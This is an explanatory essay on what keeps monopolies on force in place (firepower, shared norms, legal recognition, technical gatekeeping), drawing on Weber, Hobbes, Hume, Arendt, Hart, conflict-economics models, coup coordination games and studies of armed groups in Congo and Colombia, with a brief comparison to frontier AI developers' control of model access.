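# What sustains a monopoly on force or on a powerful capability: firepower, shared norms, legal recognition or technical gatekeeping

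## What does it mean to hold a monopoly on force or on a capability?

A body holds a monopoly on force when it claims the sole right to use physical force within a territory, or to license others to use it, and largely succeeds in upholding that claim. The idea goes back at least to the French jurist Jean Bodin in 1576 and the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes in 1651, and political scientists commonly treat it as what distinguishes states from other organisations. Exclusive control of a powerful capability also exists outside government. For example, a handful of companies decide who may use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

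People disagree about what keeps such control in place. The holder may be stronger than any challenger. People may obey because they expect everyone else to. Courts and foreign governments may treat the holder as entitled to its position, or rivals may be unable to get the means to compete.

### Weber's definition of the state

The standard definition of a monopoly on force comes from the German sociologist Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), which defines a state as the community that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a ...". Weber defined the state by its means rather than its aims because political associations have at one time or another taken up almost every task.

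That phrase contains several conditions, and a body can meet some without meeting the others. The body has to claim the monopoly. A burglar who breaks down a door uses force, but he does not claim that nobody else may do so. The claim also has to succeed, and a government in exile can assert its rights for decades without success. Success is a matter of degree. Every state has murders and robberies, but it keeps its monopoly as long as the state, rather than the victim's family, normally decides what happens to the offender. Weber set no threshold in the lecture, so a country where militias run some districts is a borderline case.

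The most troublesome word is "legitimate", which Weber explained as "considered to be legitimate". He was describing what people believe, without endorsing it. He remarked that the leaders whom the revolution of 1918 had put in charge of Germany traced their legitimacy to the will of the governed, "no matter with what right". He sorted the grounds for such beliefs into long custom, devotion to an exceptional leader, and trust in legal rules, and he added that in practice people also obey largely out of fear and hope.

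Territory matters because the claim applies to everyone in a place, including people who never agreed to it. A church or an employer, by contrast, has authority over its own members or staff.

A state can also license others to use force. Nightclub bouncers, private guards and householders who fight off an intruder all use force lawfully, but in Weber's view they have that right only as far as the state permits it. The state's monopoly is therefore on authorising force, and it can coexist with a great deal of private force.

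If the definition counts an organisation as a state only when people consider its force legitimate, then "states depend on legitimacy" is true by definition and no evidence could count against it. The looser description at the start of this section avoids this problem because it requires only a claim and a large measure of success, and leaves open whether that success depends at all on people believing in the holder's right. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, published after his death, defined power in general in a similarly open way, as the likelihood that someone can get their way against resistance, whatever that likelihood rests on.

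### Who owns the guns

A state with a monopoly on force usually doesn't own most of the firearms in its territory. The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, estimated that civilians held 857 million of the world's roughly one billion firearms in 2017, including 393 million in the United States. *Estimating Global Military-owned Firearms Numbers* (Karp, 2018) put the US armed forces' total at 4.5 million, and *Estimating Global Law Enforcement Firearms Numbers* (Karp, 2018) put the total for US police at about one million.

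| Holder | World, millions | Share of world total | United States, millions | Share of US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 857 | 84.6% | 393 | 98.6% |
| Armed forces | 133 | 13.1% | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| Police | 22.7 | 2.2% | 1.0 | 0.3% |

The US shares here are calculated from those three estimates. American civilians own about 71 firearms for every one owned by the army and police combined.

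The numbers are rough. Most governments keep their military inventories secret, the US military figure rests on old data, and Karp suspected that tens of millions of military firearms worldwide had escaped his count. These uncertainties are far too small to put military holdings above civilian ones. If the US armed forces had five times as many firearms as he listed, civilians would still own about 94 per cent of the national total. The civilian stock has probably grown since then. Morley (2026), in *Gun Group*, reported a trade association's estimate of 506.1 million through 2023, although the association built it partly from cumulative manufacturing figures and has a stake in the subject.

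Comparisons between countries also show that a population can own a very large number of guns without the state losing its monopoly on force. The Small Arms Survey counted about 121 civilian firearms per 100 residents in the United States, 53 in Yemen, 35 in Canada and fewer than one in Japan. The governments of Canada and Japan are both firmly in control, although Canadians own at least 35 times as many guns per head. Yemen has fewer than half as many civilian guns per head as the United States, yet Karp left it out of his police estimates because he was unsure that it had a functioning police force. These few countries can't establish a statistical relationship, and civil war may itself have changed how many guns Yemenis own.

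These figures are not enough to show that firepower is unimportant. The method counts a pocket pistol and a machine gun as one firearm each, and it leaves out tanks, artillery and aircraft, where governments have an overwhelming lead. It also does not measure organisation, which can make a militia with a thousand rifles more threatening to a government than a million rifles kept in separate farmhouses. Military arsenals are the largest weapons stockpiles under central control, while the 393 million American civilian guns belong to many owners who have no common command and mostly do not want one. The civilian total does include the weapons of security firms, armed groups and gangs. These are a small share of it, but the Small Arms Survey notes that they can play a disproportionate part in armed violence.

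These figures contradict the crude firepower explanation, that states prevail because they have more guns than everyone else. They are consistent with a better version, that states prevail because they can bring heavier and more organised force to bear at any given point. But organised force consists of people who follow orders, and this version doesn't explain why they do.

### Origins, persistence and justification

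Arguments about that question often slide between how a monopoly arose, what keeps it going now, and whether anyone ought to accept it.

Weber traced the monopoly on force to princes who gradually took the means of war and administration away from private holders. A feudal vassal supplied his own equipment for war and paid for the administration of his district himself, so his lord had to share power with him. Princes instead raised armies that depended on them personally, because they fed and equipped the men from their own granaries and armouries. At the end of the process, no official personally owns the money he pays out or the war machines he controls.

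The separation of soldiers from their weapons explains why a colonel can't take his regiment's tanks home as his property, but not why he refrains from turning them on the capital. Expropriation therefore doesn't fully explain what keeps a modern state going. Weber argued that rulers need both obedient staff and the material means of force, and that the staff's solidarity with the ruler rests finally on the fear of losing pay and social honour. These rewards themselves come from the ruler's domination. A salary is worth something to an officer only while the government that pays it is likely to last, and whether it lasts depends on other officers who are making the same calculation.

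Whether a monopoly is justified is a further question. A dynasty that won its land by massacre may rule three centuries later over people who have never thought of resisting, but neither the massacre nor the lack of resistance settles whether it has a right to rule. A sound moral argument against the dynasty would not bring it down by itself. Whether people's beliefs about justification are correct is a question for moral philosophy, but those beliefs can help a monopoly persist, so legitimacy in Weber's sense is part of the study of what sustains one.

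### Four possible supports and a way to test them

The candidate explanations of persistence come down to four.

- **Firepower.** Control lasts because its holder could defeat any challenger. Hobbes is the usual starting point for this view.
- **Norms.** Control lasts because enough people expect and accept that the holder will be obeyed, an idea with roots in the Scottish philosopher David Hume.
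- **Recognition.** Control lasts because domestic law or other states treat the holder as entitled to it.
- **Technical gatekeeping.** Control lasts because the holder can keep others away from the materials, knowledge, equipment or access that the capability requires.

Some of these are easy to confuse. Firepower defeats a challenger who already has weapons, while gatekeeping stops the challenger from getting them, as Weber's prince did by holding the only full armoury in the district. Recognition and norms overlap more. A statute may recognise someone as commander of the army even if the sergeants don't expect one another to follow that person, which is a matter of norms.

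Nearly every holder of a lasting monopoly has several of these supports at once, so the presence of one doesn't show that the monopoly depends on it. A more useful test is whether control survives when one support is removed and the others stay fixed. If control collapses, the missing support was necessary in that case, though perhaps not sufficient. If it survives, we can conclude only that the support was unnecessary there over the period observed, since a garrison may obey for a month after its pay stops and desert within the year.

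Policing in England and Wales shows that everyday obedience doesn't require a gun at the scene. Karp reports that fewer than one officer in twenty there is allowed to carry a firearm, yet people mostly do what the police tell them. But unarmed officers can call armed colleagues, who are backed by an army. Like most historical cases, this one therefore can't show whether people would still obey if the state had no firepower at all.

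The test is also harder to apply when the supports depend on one another or can substitute for one another. A government that loses foreign recognition may also lose its arms suppliers, so firepower does not stay fixed, and either loss could explain a later collapse. Substitution creates a different problem. Suppose that either habit or a law naming their commander would be enough to make soldiers obey. Removing only one would change nothing, so an observer who tried each removal separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

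### Three kinds of norm

"Norm" covers several kinds of rules, and evidence about one kind may not apply to another. A football match has everyday examples of each.

An *entitlement norm* is a shared rule about who may hold a capability. In football, only the referee may send a player off, and no one would take a red card from a defender seriously. A *restraint norm* limits how the holder may use the capability. The referee may send a player off for a dangerous tackle, but not for supporting a rival club. An *abstention norm* is a rule that others should not acquire the capability at all. Whistles are cheap, and spectators could ruin a match by imitating the referee's, but most don't bring them.

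People can break one of these norms while still following the others. A referee who takes a bribe violates restraint, but the players may still leave the pitch when he shows them a red card, because they still accept him as the referee. Spectators who blow their own whistles violate abstention, even if none of them wants the referee's job. Outrage at police brutality is evidence that people hold a restraint norm. It doesn't by itself show that they no longer accept the police as the body entitled to use force, and many protesters want the same police to behave better.

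### From force to AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it by using large amounts of computing power to adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights private and let customers send requests to the model over the internet, so the developer can refuse a customer or withdraw the service.

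A developer of the latter kind resembles Weber's state in some respects. It decides who may use the capability and on what terms, and it can license others to pass on access. Its engineers, like the officials of a modern state, work with means they do not personally own. Its control is also a matter of degree, since a few users getting round the restrictions don't end it, just as a few robberies don't end a state's.

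The resemblance has limits. A developer has exclusive control over its own model, but it normally claims no right to stop a competitor from building another, and several companies may have frontier models at the same time. It also governs no territory. A model has many uses besides coercion, and the people who want to use it are usually customers who can go elsewhere. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, whereas a stolen rifle is missing from the armoury, so the developer may not notice that it no longer has exclusive control.

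The largest difference between the two kinds of monopoly is who protects them. An army can defend its own arsenal, but a company has to call the police if its data centre comes under armed attack and go to court if a former employee steals its secrets. Any firepower that protects the company's control belongs to a state, whose officials have their own views about who should have the capability.

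## How far does superior firepower explain a state's monopoly?

Superior firepower explains a good deal about how rulers win control of a territory and why they then find it worth governing, but much less about why their soldiers follow orders.

### From Hobbes to Orwell

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that agreements are worth little unless someone can enforce them: "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Suppose two villages promise to stop stealing each other's cattle. Both would gain from peace, but each has reason to fear that the other will go back to raiding once nobody is watching. Hobbes thought partiality, pride and the wish for revenge would overcome people's sense of justice unless a visible power made them afraid of punishment. His argument explains why the villagers have reason to want an enforcer stronger than either village, but not how anyone would become that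 strong.

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the American sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) compared the rulers of early modern Europe to gangsters running a protection racket. A king at war needed money, and to raise it he had to put down armed rivals at home and keep other predators away from the people who paid his taxes. The revenue then paid for more war. Rulers weren't trying to build national states. By Tilly's account, the great majority of the political units competing in Europe in 1500 disappeared over the next few centuries, as other would-be states destroyed or absorbed them. The states that remain descend from the winners, which helps explain why they are good at fighting and taxing.

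Tilly thought that force could also produce a kind of legitimacy, which he defined, unlike Weber, as the likelihood that other authorities will uphold a ruler's decisions. A town magistrate, for example, has an obvious reason to uphold the decisions of a king with an army nearby. But Tilly did not claim that government rests "only" or "ultimately" on the threat of violence, so he is a more moderate advocate of the firepower account than the comparison with gangsters suggests.

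A gang that can beat everyone else may do better to stay and tax people than to steal everything and move on. The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) explains why. When many "roving bandits" rob the same farmers, no bandit gains by leaving them enough to plant next year, since another will take it. A "stationary bandit" who has driven off the competition can take part of every harvest as tax, and he gains from keeping the peace because a richer population pays him more. But he must expect to stay long enough for the taxes to exceed what he could seize at once. If an ox is worth 100 coins and brings in 10 coins of tax a year, taxing its owner brings in more than taking the ox only if the ruler stays for more than ten years.

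The English writer George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that power tends to collect in few hands when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Workshops almost anywhere could make muskets, which helped the American and French revolutions succeed. Tanks, battleships and bombers favoured rich industrial states. Orwell counted five countries able to wage war on the largest scale in 1939 and only three by 1945. He expected the atomic bomb to continue the trend, because only three or four countries seemed capable of building one.

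Orwell argued that states generally have more power over ordinary people when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, though he allowed for exceptions. This helps to explain how the American state keeps its monopoly on force despite widespread gun ownership, since rifles no longer decide wars. The cost of a weapon can also act as technical gatekeeping.

### How much difference an advantage makes

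Economists who study conflict often use a formula called a contest success function. The version associated with the American economist Jack Hirshleifer is:

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

Here *a* and *b* are the fighting strengths of two sides, measured in the same units, and *p* is the probability that the first side wins. The exponent *m* measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. If *m* were zero, both sides would have an even chance, whatever their strengths. The higher *m* is, the closer a modest lead comes to guaranteeing victory. In mountains, *m* may be low enough for scattered fighters to hold out against a much larger army, but it would be higher if they fought in open desert under hostile aircraft.

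Suppose a government is twice as strong as a rebel force, so *a* is 2 and *b* is 1. If *m* is 1, the government's chance of winning is 2/(2 + 1), or 67 per cent. If *m* is 4, the chance rises to 16/(16 + 1), or 94 per cent.

Even a ruler with a 94 per cent chance of defeating each challenger has only about a 55 per cent chance of defeating ten in a row. The last column of the table gives the advantage a ruler would need over each challenger to have a 95 per cent chance of defeating all ten. The calculation treats the contests as independent and ignores the ruler's losses in earlier ones.

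| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning once with twice the rival's strength | Strength needed, as a multiple of each rival's, for a 95% chance of winning ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | about 38,000 |
| 1 | 67% | 194 |
| 2 | 80% | 14 |
| 4 | 94% | 3.7 |

A decisive technology also tends to leave one holder, because the winner can spend its gains on more weapons. Suppose *p* is the share of a territory's wealth that the first side captures, and both sides spend the same fraction of their wealth on arms for the next round. The ratio between their strengths is then raised to the power *m* each round. If *m* is 1, a two-to-one advantage stays the same. If *m* is 4, it grows to 16 to one after one round and 65,536 to one after two, which leaves the weaker side with almost nothing. If *m* is 0.5, the advantage shrinks to 1.4 to one and then 1.2 to one, so two armed powers can coexist.

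The weaker side may be able to escape this result by spending more of its wealth on weapons or finding allies. Hobbes observed that the weakest man can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others who face the same danger.

A more basic limitation is that the formula takes each side's strength as given. A government with 100,000 soldiers is twice as strong as 50,000 equally good rebels only if all its soldiers fight. If a quarter of them change sides, each side has 75,000, and the government's chance of winning falls to 50 per cent whatever the value of *m*. The drop is 17 percentage points if *m* is 1, but 44 points if *m* is 4. So technology that makes a united army nearly unbeatable also increases the damage to the government's chances if the army splits.

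### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Historians know little about how the first states formed, because states produced most of the early records. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, researchers have a rare chance to study a similar process while witnesses are alive. The government lost direct control of much of the east in the 1990s, and militias, foreign-backed groups and units of the national army set up their own local monopolies on force.

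Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, asked when armed groups choose to do this. His survey teams spent a week in each of 239 villages, working with elders and people from the mining trade to reconstruct a yearly history of the village and its mines from 1995 to 2013. The data cover 411 mines. He compared how armed groups behaved in places with and without particular minerals as world prices changed. He used US prices because a militia can affect the price at its own mine but has little influence on US prices.

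The first large change came in 2000, when manufacturers rushed to buy coltan, an ore used in electronics, after Sony announced a new games console. The price rose from $90 to $590 per kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Coltan is bulky, and one miner might produce 20 kilograms in a day, so an armed group can tax it by putting a roadblock at the exit of the mine. Gold, whose price rose steeply after 2006, is much harder to tax because a miner produces only a few grams a day, which he can hide or swallow.

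Armed groups responded to both price rises, but in different places. Doubling the coltan price raised an index of armed control at coltan mines by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how much places typically differ). The index combined taxes on output, entry fees, a monopoly on violence and the provision of security. The effect was concentrated near airstrips, where traders could fly the ore out. Doubling the gold price raised a similar index by 0.33 standard deviations in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their income. Groups there sold work permits, taxed the food market and built up a staff to collect the money.

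These results fit Olson's argument that bandits settle where there is something worth taxing. They also show that guns alone don't produce a local monopoly, since armed groups had been in the region for years before the rise in coltan's price gave them a reason to hold the mines. But the groups may also have spent some of the new income on weapons, so the study can't completely separate the motive for control from the means. It also relies on people's memories of events up to two decades old, although the teams cross-checked villagers' accounts against private interviews with households.

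The best evidence for the firepower account comes from what villagers thought of their rulers. Sánchez de la Sierra recorded 615 episodes in which an armed group controlled a village. Foreign-linked groups and regional militias accounted for 56 per cent of these. Households said they had regarded the regional militias as legitimate in 20 per cent of cases and the foreign-linked groups in 17 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for militias that villagers had formed themselves and 69 per cent for army units. So an armed group can control a village that mostly rejects its right to rule, at least for a time. The strongest groups also tended to hold the most profitable places, as the firepower account predicts.

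But most groups did more than threaten people. They ran propaganda campaigns in 41 per cent of the episodes and governed through the existing chiefs in 45 per cent. One militia, the Nduma Defense of Congo-Renouvelé, had courts, an anthem and an office for relations with civilians. In 2017 it taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages with only 2,377 fighters and administrators, about one for every 16 taxpayers. Its arsenal included 2,028 AK-47s, but also 1,198 machetes and 1,180 spears. Cheap rifles helped the group escape the Congolese state, much as Orwell would have expected, but the group ruled the villagers itself.

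Control could also end without a stronger challenger winning a battle. In a 2003 peace agreement, the main armed groups committed to withdraw and join the national army, and by 2005 they had left most of the municipalities they held.

Trying to remove a stationary bandit by force can make life worse for the people he taxes. In *On the Ends of the State*, Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues studied a military operation that stopped Congolese rebels from collecting taxes. The rebels began plundering the citizens they had previously preferred to tax, much as Olson's ruler seizes property when he doesn't expect to be around for next year's payment. Negotiating with rebels avoided the plunder, but it damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

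### Why a state may tolerate armed rivals

*The Monopoly of Violence* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos, 2013) argues that an elected government may prefer to leave some armed rivals alone, even if it is strong enough to remove them, because armed groups can deliver votes. Under the firepower account, by contrast, we would normally expect a state that strong to remove its rivals.

In simplified notation, their model has the governing party remove paramilitaries from a region if:

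g + k(f − c) > 0

Here *g* is the direct gain from removing the paramilitaries, such as extra tax revenue and security, minus the cost of the operation. The party would win a share *f* of the region's vote in a free election, and it wins a share *c* while the paramilitaries control the voting. Those votes are worth *k* to the party, and *k* rises with the rewards of staying in office.

Suppose that *g* is 2 and *k* is 10, and that the party would get 40 per cent of a free vote but gets 70 per cent under paramilitary control. The total is 2 + 10(0.4 − 0.7), or −1, so the party leaves the paramilitaries in place even though removing them would bring a net gain in money and security. If paramilitary control gave it only 50 per cent of the vote, the total would be +1 and the party would remove them.

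Colombia had two main kinds of armed group outside the state at the time. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) were left-wing guerrillas who wanted to overthrow the government. Right-wing paramilitaries, most of whom had united in 1997 as the United Self-Defense Organization of Colombia (AUC), fought the guerrillas but did not aim to overthrow the government themselves. In 2001 AUC leaders and a number of politicians signed a secret pact to "refound" the country. Because the pact marked the paramilitaries' entry into national politics, Acemoglu and colleagues could compare elections held before and after it, between 1991 and 2006. They classed a municipality as having a high paramilitary presence if its rate of paramilitary attacks from 1997 to 2001 was in the top quarter.

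In municipalities where paramilitaries were strong, the Senate vote share of "third parties", those outside the traditional parties and the left, rose from 21.4 to 52.7 per cent. Many of these parties had links to paramilitaries. Their share rose by about 12 percentage points less elsewhere, from 26.0 to 45.0 per cent. Of the 20 senators who drew the largest share of their votes from paramilitary areas, two had been convicted of paramilitary links by May 2009, another five were under arrest and three more were under investigation.

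Paramilitaries also tended to persist where the model predicts, in areas that voted heavily for President Álvaro Uribe but had previously leaned towards more liberal candidates. Acemoglu and colleagues treat this as a correlation. Voters in these areas might have moved to the right without coercion, although reports of paramilitaries confiscating identity cards and threatening to kill people over election results make it unlikely that this fully explains the pattern. There is also no direct evidence of a formal alliance with Uribe, who negotiated the paramilitaries' demobilisation and extradited 14 of their leaders to the United States.

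The Colombian case therefore doesn't refute the view that a state needs firepower to establish a monopoly. The study doesn't directly measure whether the army could have won in each municipality, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that state weakness matters, for example in explaining why FARC survived. But the case suggests that a state may not use its strength when its leaders benefit from a rival's presence.

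A dictator who needs no votes would not have this reason to tolerate paramilitaries. But Acemoglu and colleagues point out that he may still leave his monopoly incomplete, because an army strong enough to defeat every rival could also overthrow him.

### Who controls the ruler's soldiers?

The main objection to the firepower account is that the people who hold a ruler's weapons can turn them against him, as some do in a coup. No ruler can personally overpower an army. He has firepower only while other people are willing to carry out his orders, which is why Hume held that rulers depend on opinion. It would be circular to say that soldiers obey because the ruler is stronger than they are, since he is stronger only if soldiers obey him.

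A defender of the account can reply that the ruler doesn't need everyone's obedience, because a small, well-paid guard may be enough. Suppose he collects 10 coins a year from each of 100,000 households. With half of this he can pay 1,000 guards 500 coins each, fifty times what any household pays him. The guards only have to be stronger than any group that organises against them, not stronger than the whole population. They can also arrest disloyal officers in the regular army before a conspiracy spreads. The Nduma militia's ratio of one member to 16 taxpayers suggests that a fairly small organisation can govern a much larger population.

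This reply greatly reduces the number of people whose obedience needs explaining, but it has two weaknesses. First, the guard can control a larger army only while that army stays divided. If 20,000 equally capable soldiers moved together against 1,000 guards, the guards would have less than a 5 per cent chance of winning even if *m* were only 1. Second, pay secures loyalty to whoever provides it, and that may not be the ruler. An officer who can tax a gold mine has less need of a salary from the capital. Many former rebels who joined Congo's army after 2003 kept their old chains of command and collected illegal taxes for themselves.

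A ruler and his guards also face Hobbes's problem. He promises to pay them and they promise to protect him, but nobody stronger can enforce the bargain. The guards could kill him and divide the treasury. The prospect of many more years' pay gives them a reason not to, just as the prospect of many years' tax restrains Olson's stationary bandit. But a guard who stays loyal while the others revolt may die with the ruler, and if he revolts alone he will probably be killed. So even if the ruler doubles his pay, each guard still has to judge what the rest will do.

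## How can shared expectations keep armed people obedient?

The norm account holds that armed people obey a ruler largely because of what they expect one another to do. A soldier who expects nearly everyone around him to obey has a strong reason to obey too, even if he dislikes the ruler and carries the same rifle as potential rebels.

### Hume's argument from opinion

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), Hume tried to explain how a few people govern so many. He thought the governed would always have more force because they outnumber their rulers, so rulers must survive on what he called opinion. He applied this even to military despots. A sultan of Egypt could drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his Mamelukes, who were slave soldiers, "like men, by their opinion". Mamelukes had killed a sultan and taken over the country in 1250.

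Hume accepted that people also obey out of fear and the hope of reward, but he denied that either could establish a government by itself. A tyrant can overpower only a few people with his own strength. A villager who fears him is afraid of the men he might send, and those men have to be willing to go. Hume wrote that any power a tyrant has beyond his bodily strength rests "either on our own opinion, or on the presumed opinion of others". The hope of reward depends on opinion in a similar way, since people won't hope for a pension from a king they expect to lose power soon.

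Hume distinguishes two kinds of opinion. Opinion of interest is the belief that government is useful and that the present one is as good as any other that could easily replace it. Opinion of right is mainly the belief that the ruler is entitled to power, though it also includes beliefs about who is entitled to property. Hume thought people readily come to see any long-lasting government as entitled to power. He wrote that opinion of interest makes a government secure if it prevails among "those who have the force in their hands", so a ruler may not need a contented public.

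A small, organised guard can be stronger than a scattered population, so Hume oversimplified when he claimed that force is always on the side of the governed. But his argument that rulers depend on opinion still holds, because the guards outnumber the ruler too.

A more serious problem is that "opinion" can cover almost anything. If "the guards will shoot me" counts as an opinion, then every ruler rules by opinion and no evidence could show otherwise. The norm account needs the narrower claim that a change in what armed people expect of one another, or in who they think is entitled to command, can change whom they obey even if no weapons change hands.

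Hobbes is famous for his emphasis on the sword, but he also thought that power rests on opinion. In *Behemoth*, his history of the causes of the English civil wars, he wrote that "the power of the mighty hath no foundation but in the opinion and belief" of the people. One speaker in the book, which is a dialogue, considers whether an army could make people obey the law, then asks what would make the army obey. Hobbes blamed the wars partly on preachers and universities that had taught people the wrong ideas about whom they should obey. This is compatible with *Leviathan*, because force can make two villages keep their agreement only after someone has persuaded the armed men to enforce it.

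### Arendt on power and violence

The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought that political theorists had confused power with violence. In *On violence*, Arendt (1969) used "power" for people's ability to act together and "violence" for the use of implements to coerce. Power needs numbers, whereas one man with a machine gun can terrorise a crowd. But he can't run a country that way, because even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. Arendt argued that outnumbered slave owners stayed in control because they were organised and stood by one another, and that better weapons alone would not have been enough.

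Some theorists of revolution had predicted that uprisings would become rarer as governments acquired more destructive weapons. Arendt replied that governments had always been far better armed than their subjects, so further improvements made hardly any difference. A government's advantage lasts only while its soldiers and police will use the weapons. Once they refuse, the weapons may change hands. Arendt noted that this sometimes took only a few hours in the Hungarian revolution of 1956.

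Part of Arendt's argument is true by definition. If "power" means acting together, a gun can't produce it. Her factual claim is that large-scale violence requires cooperation among the people who carry it out. She didn't think it also requires cooperation from their victims, and her argument doesn't imply that. She wrote that violence can always destroy power, and that Gandhi's nonviolent campaign would have ended in massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British.

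So it matters whose opinions we mean, because armed groups can control people who oppose them. When Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia in 1968, almost the whole population opposed them, but the crews answered to commanders in Moscow. Militias in eastern Congo likewise held villages where few households considered them legitimate.

### Hart's gunman

If power were only the ability to have one's commands obeyed, it would be hard to say how a policeman's order differs from a gunman's. Arendt took this point from the political theorist Alexander Passerin d'Entrèves. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had already offered an account of the difference in *The Concept of Law* (1961).

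Hart criticised the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who described laws as orders, backed by threats, from someone the population habitually obeys. On this view, a state is like a gunman who tells a bank clerk to hand over the money, except that the state commands more people and does so for longer. Hart observed that we would say the clerk "was obliged" to hand over the money, but not that he "had an obligation" to.

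The gunman picture doesn't explain succession well. Suppose King Rex dies and his son, Rex II, gives his first order. Nobody has had time to form a habit of obeying Rex II, and he hasn't punished anyone yet. The judges still treat his order as law because they already accept a rule that the eldest son succeeds. A gunman's son who inherited the gun would have to threaten people himself before they obeyed him. The rule of succession is an entitlement norm, and it lets obedience pass from one person to another without the successor first having to prove his strength.

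Hart allowed that most citizens might obey out of fear alone, but he thought the officials couldn't all do so. They need a common rule for identifying the law and have to treat departures from it as mistakes. They don't have to think the rule is morally good. Some may follow it out of self-interest or tradition, and others because they want to do what their colleagues do.

### A coup among 100 officers

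A simple game shows how much can depend on what colleagues do. Suppose there are 100 officers with identical weapons, and a coup succeeds if at least 60 of them join. Each officer decides whether to join without knowing what the others have chosen. The numbers below show how good or bad each result is for an officer.

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Officer joins | 1 | −9 |
| Officer stays loyal | −1 | 0 |

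An officer who joins a coup might be promoted if it succeeds, but he will be imprisoned or killed if it fails, and that loss is much greater than the gain from a promotion. If he stays loyal and the coup succeeds, he loses a little because the new rulers don't trust him.

Let *p* be the chance of success as he sees it, and ignore the small chance that his own choice decides the outcome. Joining gives him an average of p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9, which is 10p − 9. Staying loyal gives him −p. He should join only if:

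10p − 9 > −p, or p > 9/11

That is about 82 per cent, so an officer who thinks the coup has a 75 per cent chance of success will help to defend the government.

An officer who joins alone gets −9 instead of 0, while one who stays loyal when everyone else joins gets −1 instead of 1. So all staying loyal and all joining are both stable, even though the officers and their rifles are the same in each case. Each is a coordination equilibrium, a pattern that people follow because they expect others to follow it. A split doesn't last, because if 70 officers join, the other 30 wish they had joined too, and if 40 join, all 40 wish they had stayed loyal.

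If all 100 officers joined, each would get 1 instead of 0. But they may stay loyal for years because no one wants to be among the first ten. A government can therefore survive even if everyone who could overthrow it wants it gone.

A fairly small change in expectations can reverse the result. Suppose an officer thinks his colleagues decide independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of joining. The chance that at least 60 of the other 99 join is then about 49 per cent, so he stays loyal. If he thinks each has a 70 per cent chance, the chance that at least 60 join rises to about 98 per cent, so he joins.

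The ruler can make loyalty more attractive by punishing failed plotters more severely. If an officer loses *c* by joining a failed coup, and the other payoffs stay the same, the officer joins only if *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + 2).

| Loss from joining a failed coup (*c*) | Confidence an officer needs before joining |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 9 | 82% |
| 18 | 90% |
| 98 | 98% |

Offering officers a bonus of 9 for staying loyal through a failed coup has the same effect as raising the penalty for joining one from 9 to 18. Either measure can make a coup much less likely to start, because officers need more confidence that others will join before they join themselves. But neither raises the required confidence to 100 per cent, so an officer who is sure that the others will join still joins. The penalty also depends on obedience, because other officers have to arrest the plotters and carry out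 the sentence.

Officers may keep obeying a ruler even when each of them knows that the others hate him. Each may doubt that the others know how widely the hatred is shared, and so doubt that they will act. The officers lack common knowledge, which is something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. If a conspirator sent 100 officers private letters announcing a rising at dawn, each would wonder who else had received one. Reading the letter aloud to them on parade would remove that doubt, but each officer would still have to judge whether the others meant to act.

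### How laws and constitutions change expectations

People who need to coordinate often choose whatever stands out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling described an informal experiment in which he asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone they couldn't contact. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. The booth has no special advantages as a meeting place, but people expected others to think of it. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point.

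The American political scientist Barry Weingast applied the idea to constitutions in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). Suppose our 100 officers all want to resist a president who goes too far, but they disagree about what counts as too far. One would act if he closed a newspaper, another only if he cancelled an election. After each abuse, every officer thinks his colleagues have a 60 per cent chance of acting, so nobody acts. Now suppose that the constitution allows two terms and the president announces a third. Every officer can see the breach and knows that the others can see it too. If this raises their estimate to 70 per cent, the officers will act. A president who foresees this has a good reason to leave on time, so the limit holds even though nobody stronger than the president enforces it.

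This is a partial answer to Hobbes's worry that agreements need an enforcer. But Weingast also showed why coordination is hard. In his model, two groups of citizens can depose a ruler only if both resist him, and the ruler can rob one group and share the proceeds with the other. He argued that England escaped this problem after 1688. James II had antagonised both main political factions, the Whigs and the Tories, and after removing him they agreed on a list of things a king may not do. Each side then knew which royal actions the other would regard as an offence. A written list like this won't restrain a ruler if people expect one another to ignore it.

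Weingast and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield extended the argument from constitutions to law in general in *What Is Law?* (2012). In their model, no state punishes anyone. Buyers can punish a dishonest seller by boycotting him, but the boycott works only if enough of them join, and they disagree about what counts as cheating. They can act together if a respected body publicly classifies each kind of conduct as wrongful or acceptable. Hadfield and Weingast thought this helps explain why legal rules are usually public, clear and consistent, since buyers couldn't coordinate on secret rules or contradictory ones. The model also implies that a community could have law before anyone had a monopoly on force. If so, shared law might help a state organise its force in the first place, although a model can show only that this is possible.

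Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, went further in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), arguing that a law works by changing what people expect of one another. Economists commonly assume that a speeding law works by making speeding more expensive. Basu objected that a fine costs the driver nothing unless a police officer imposes it, and the officer is also deciding what to do. She may write the ticket because she expects trouble from her superior if she doesn't, and her superior may have similar expectations about someone else. After a legislature passes a law, everybody can still do whatever they could do the day before. On Basu's view, the law can therefore only move people to a pattern of behaviour that could already have sustained itself.

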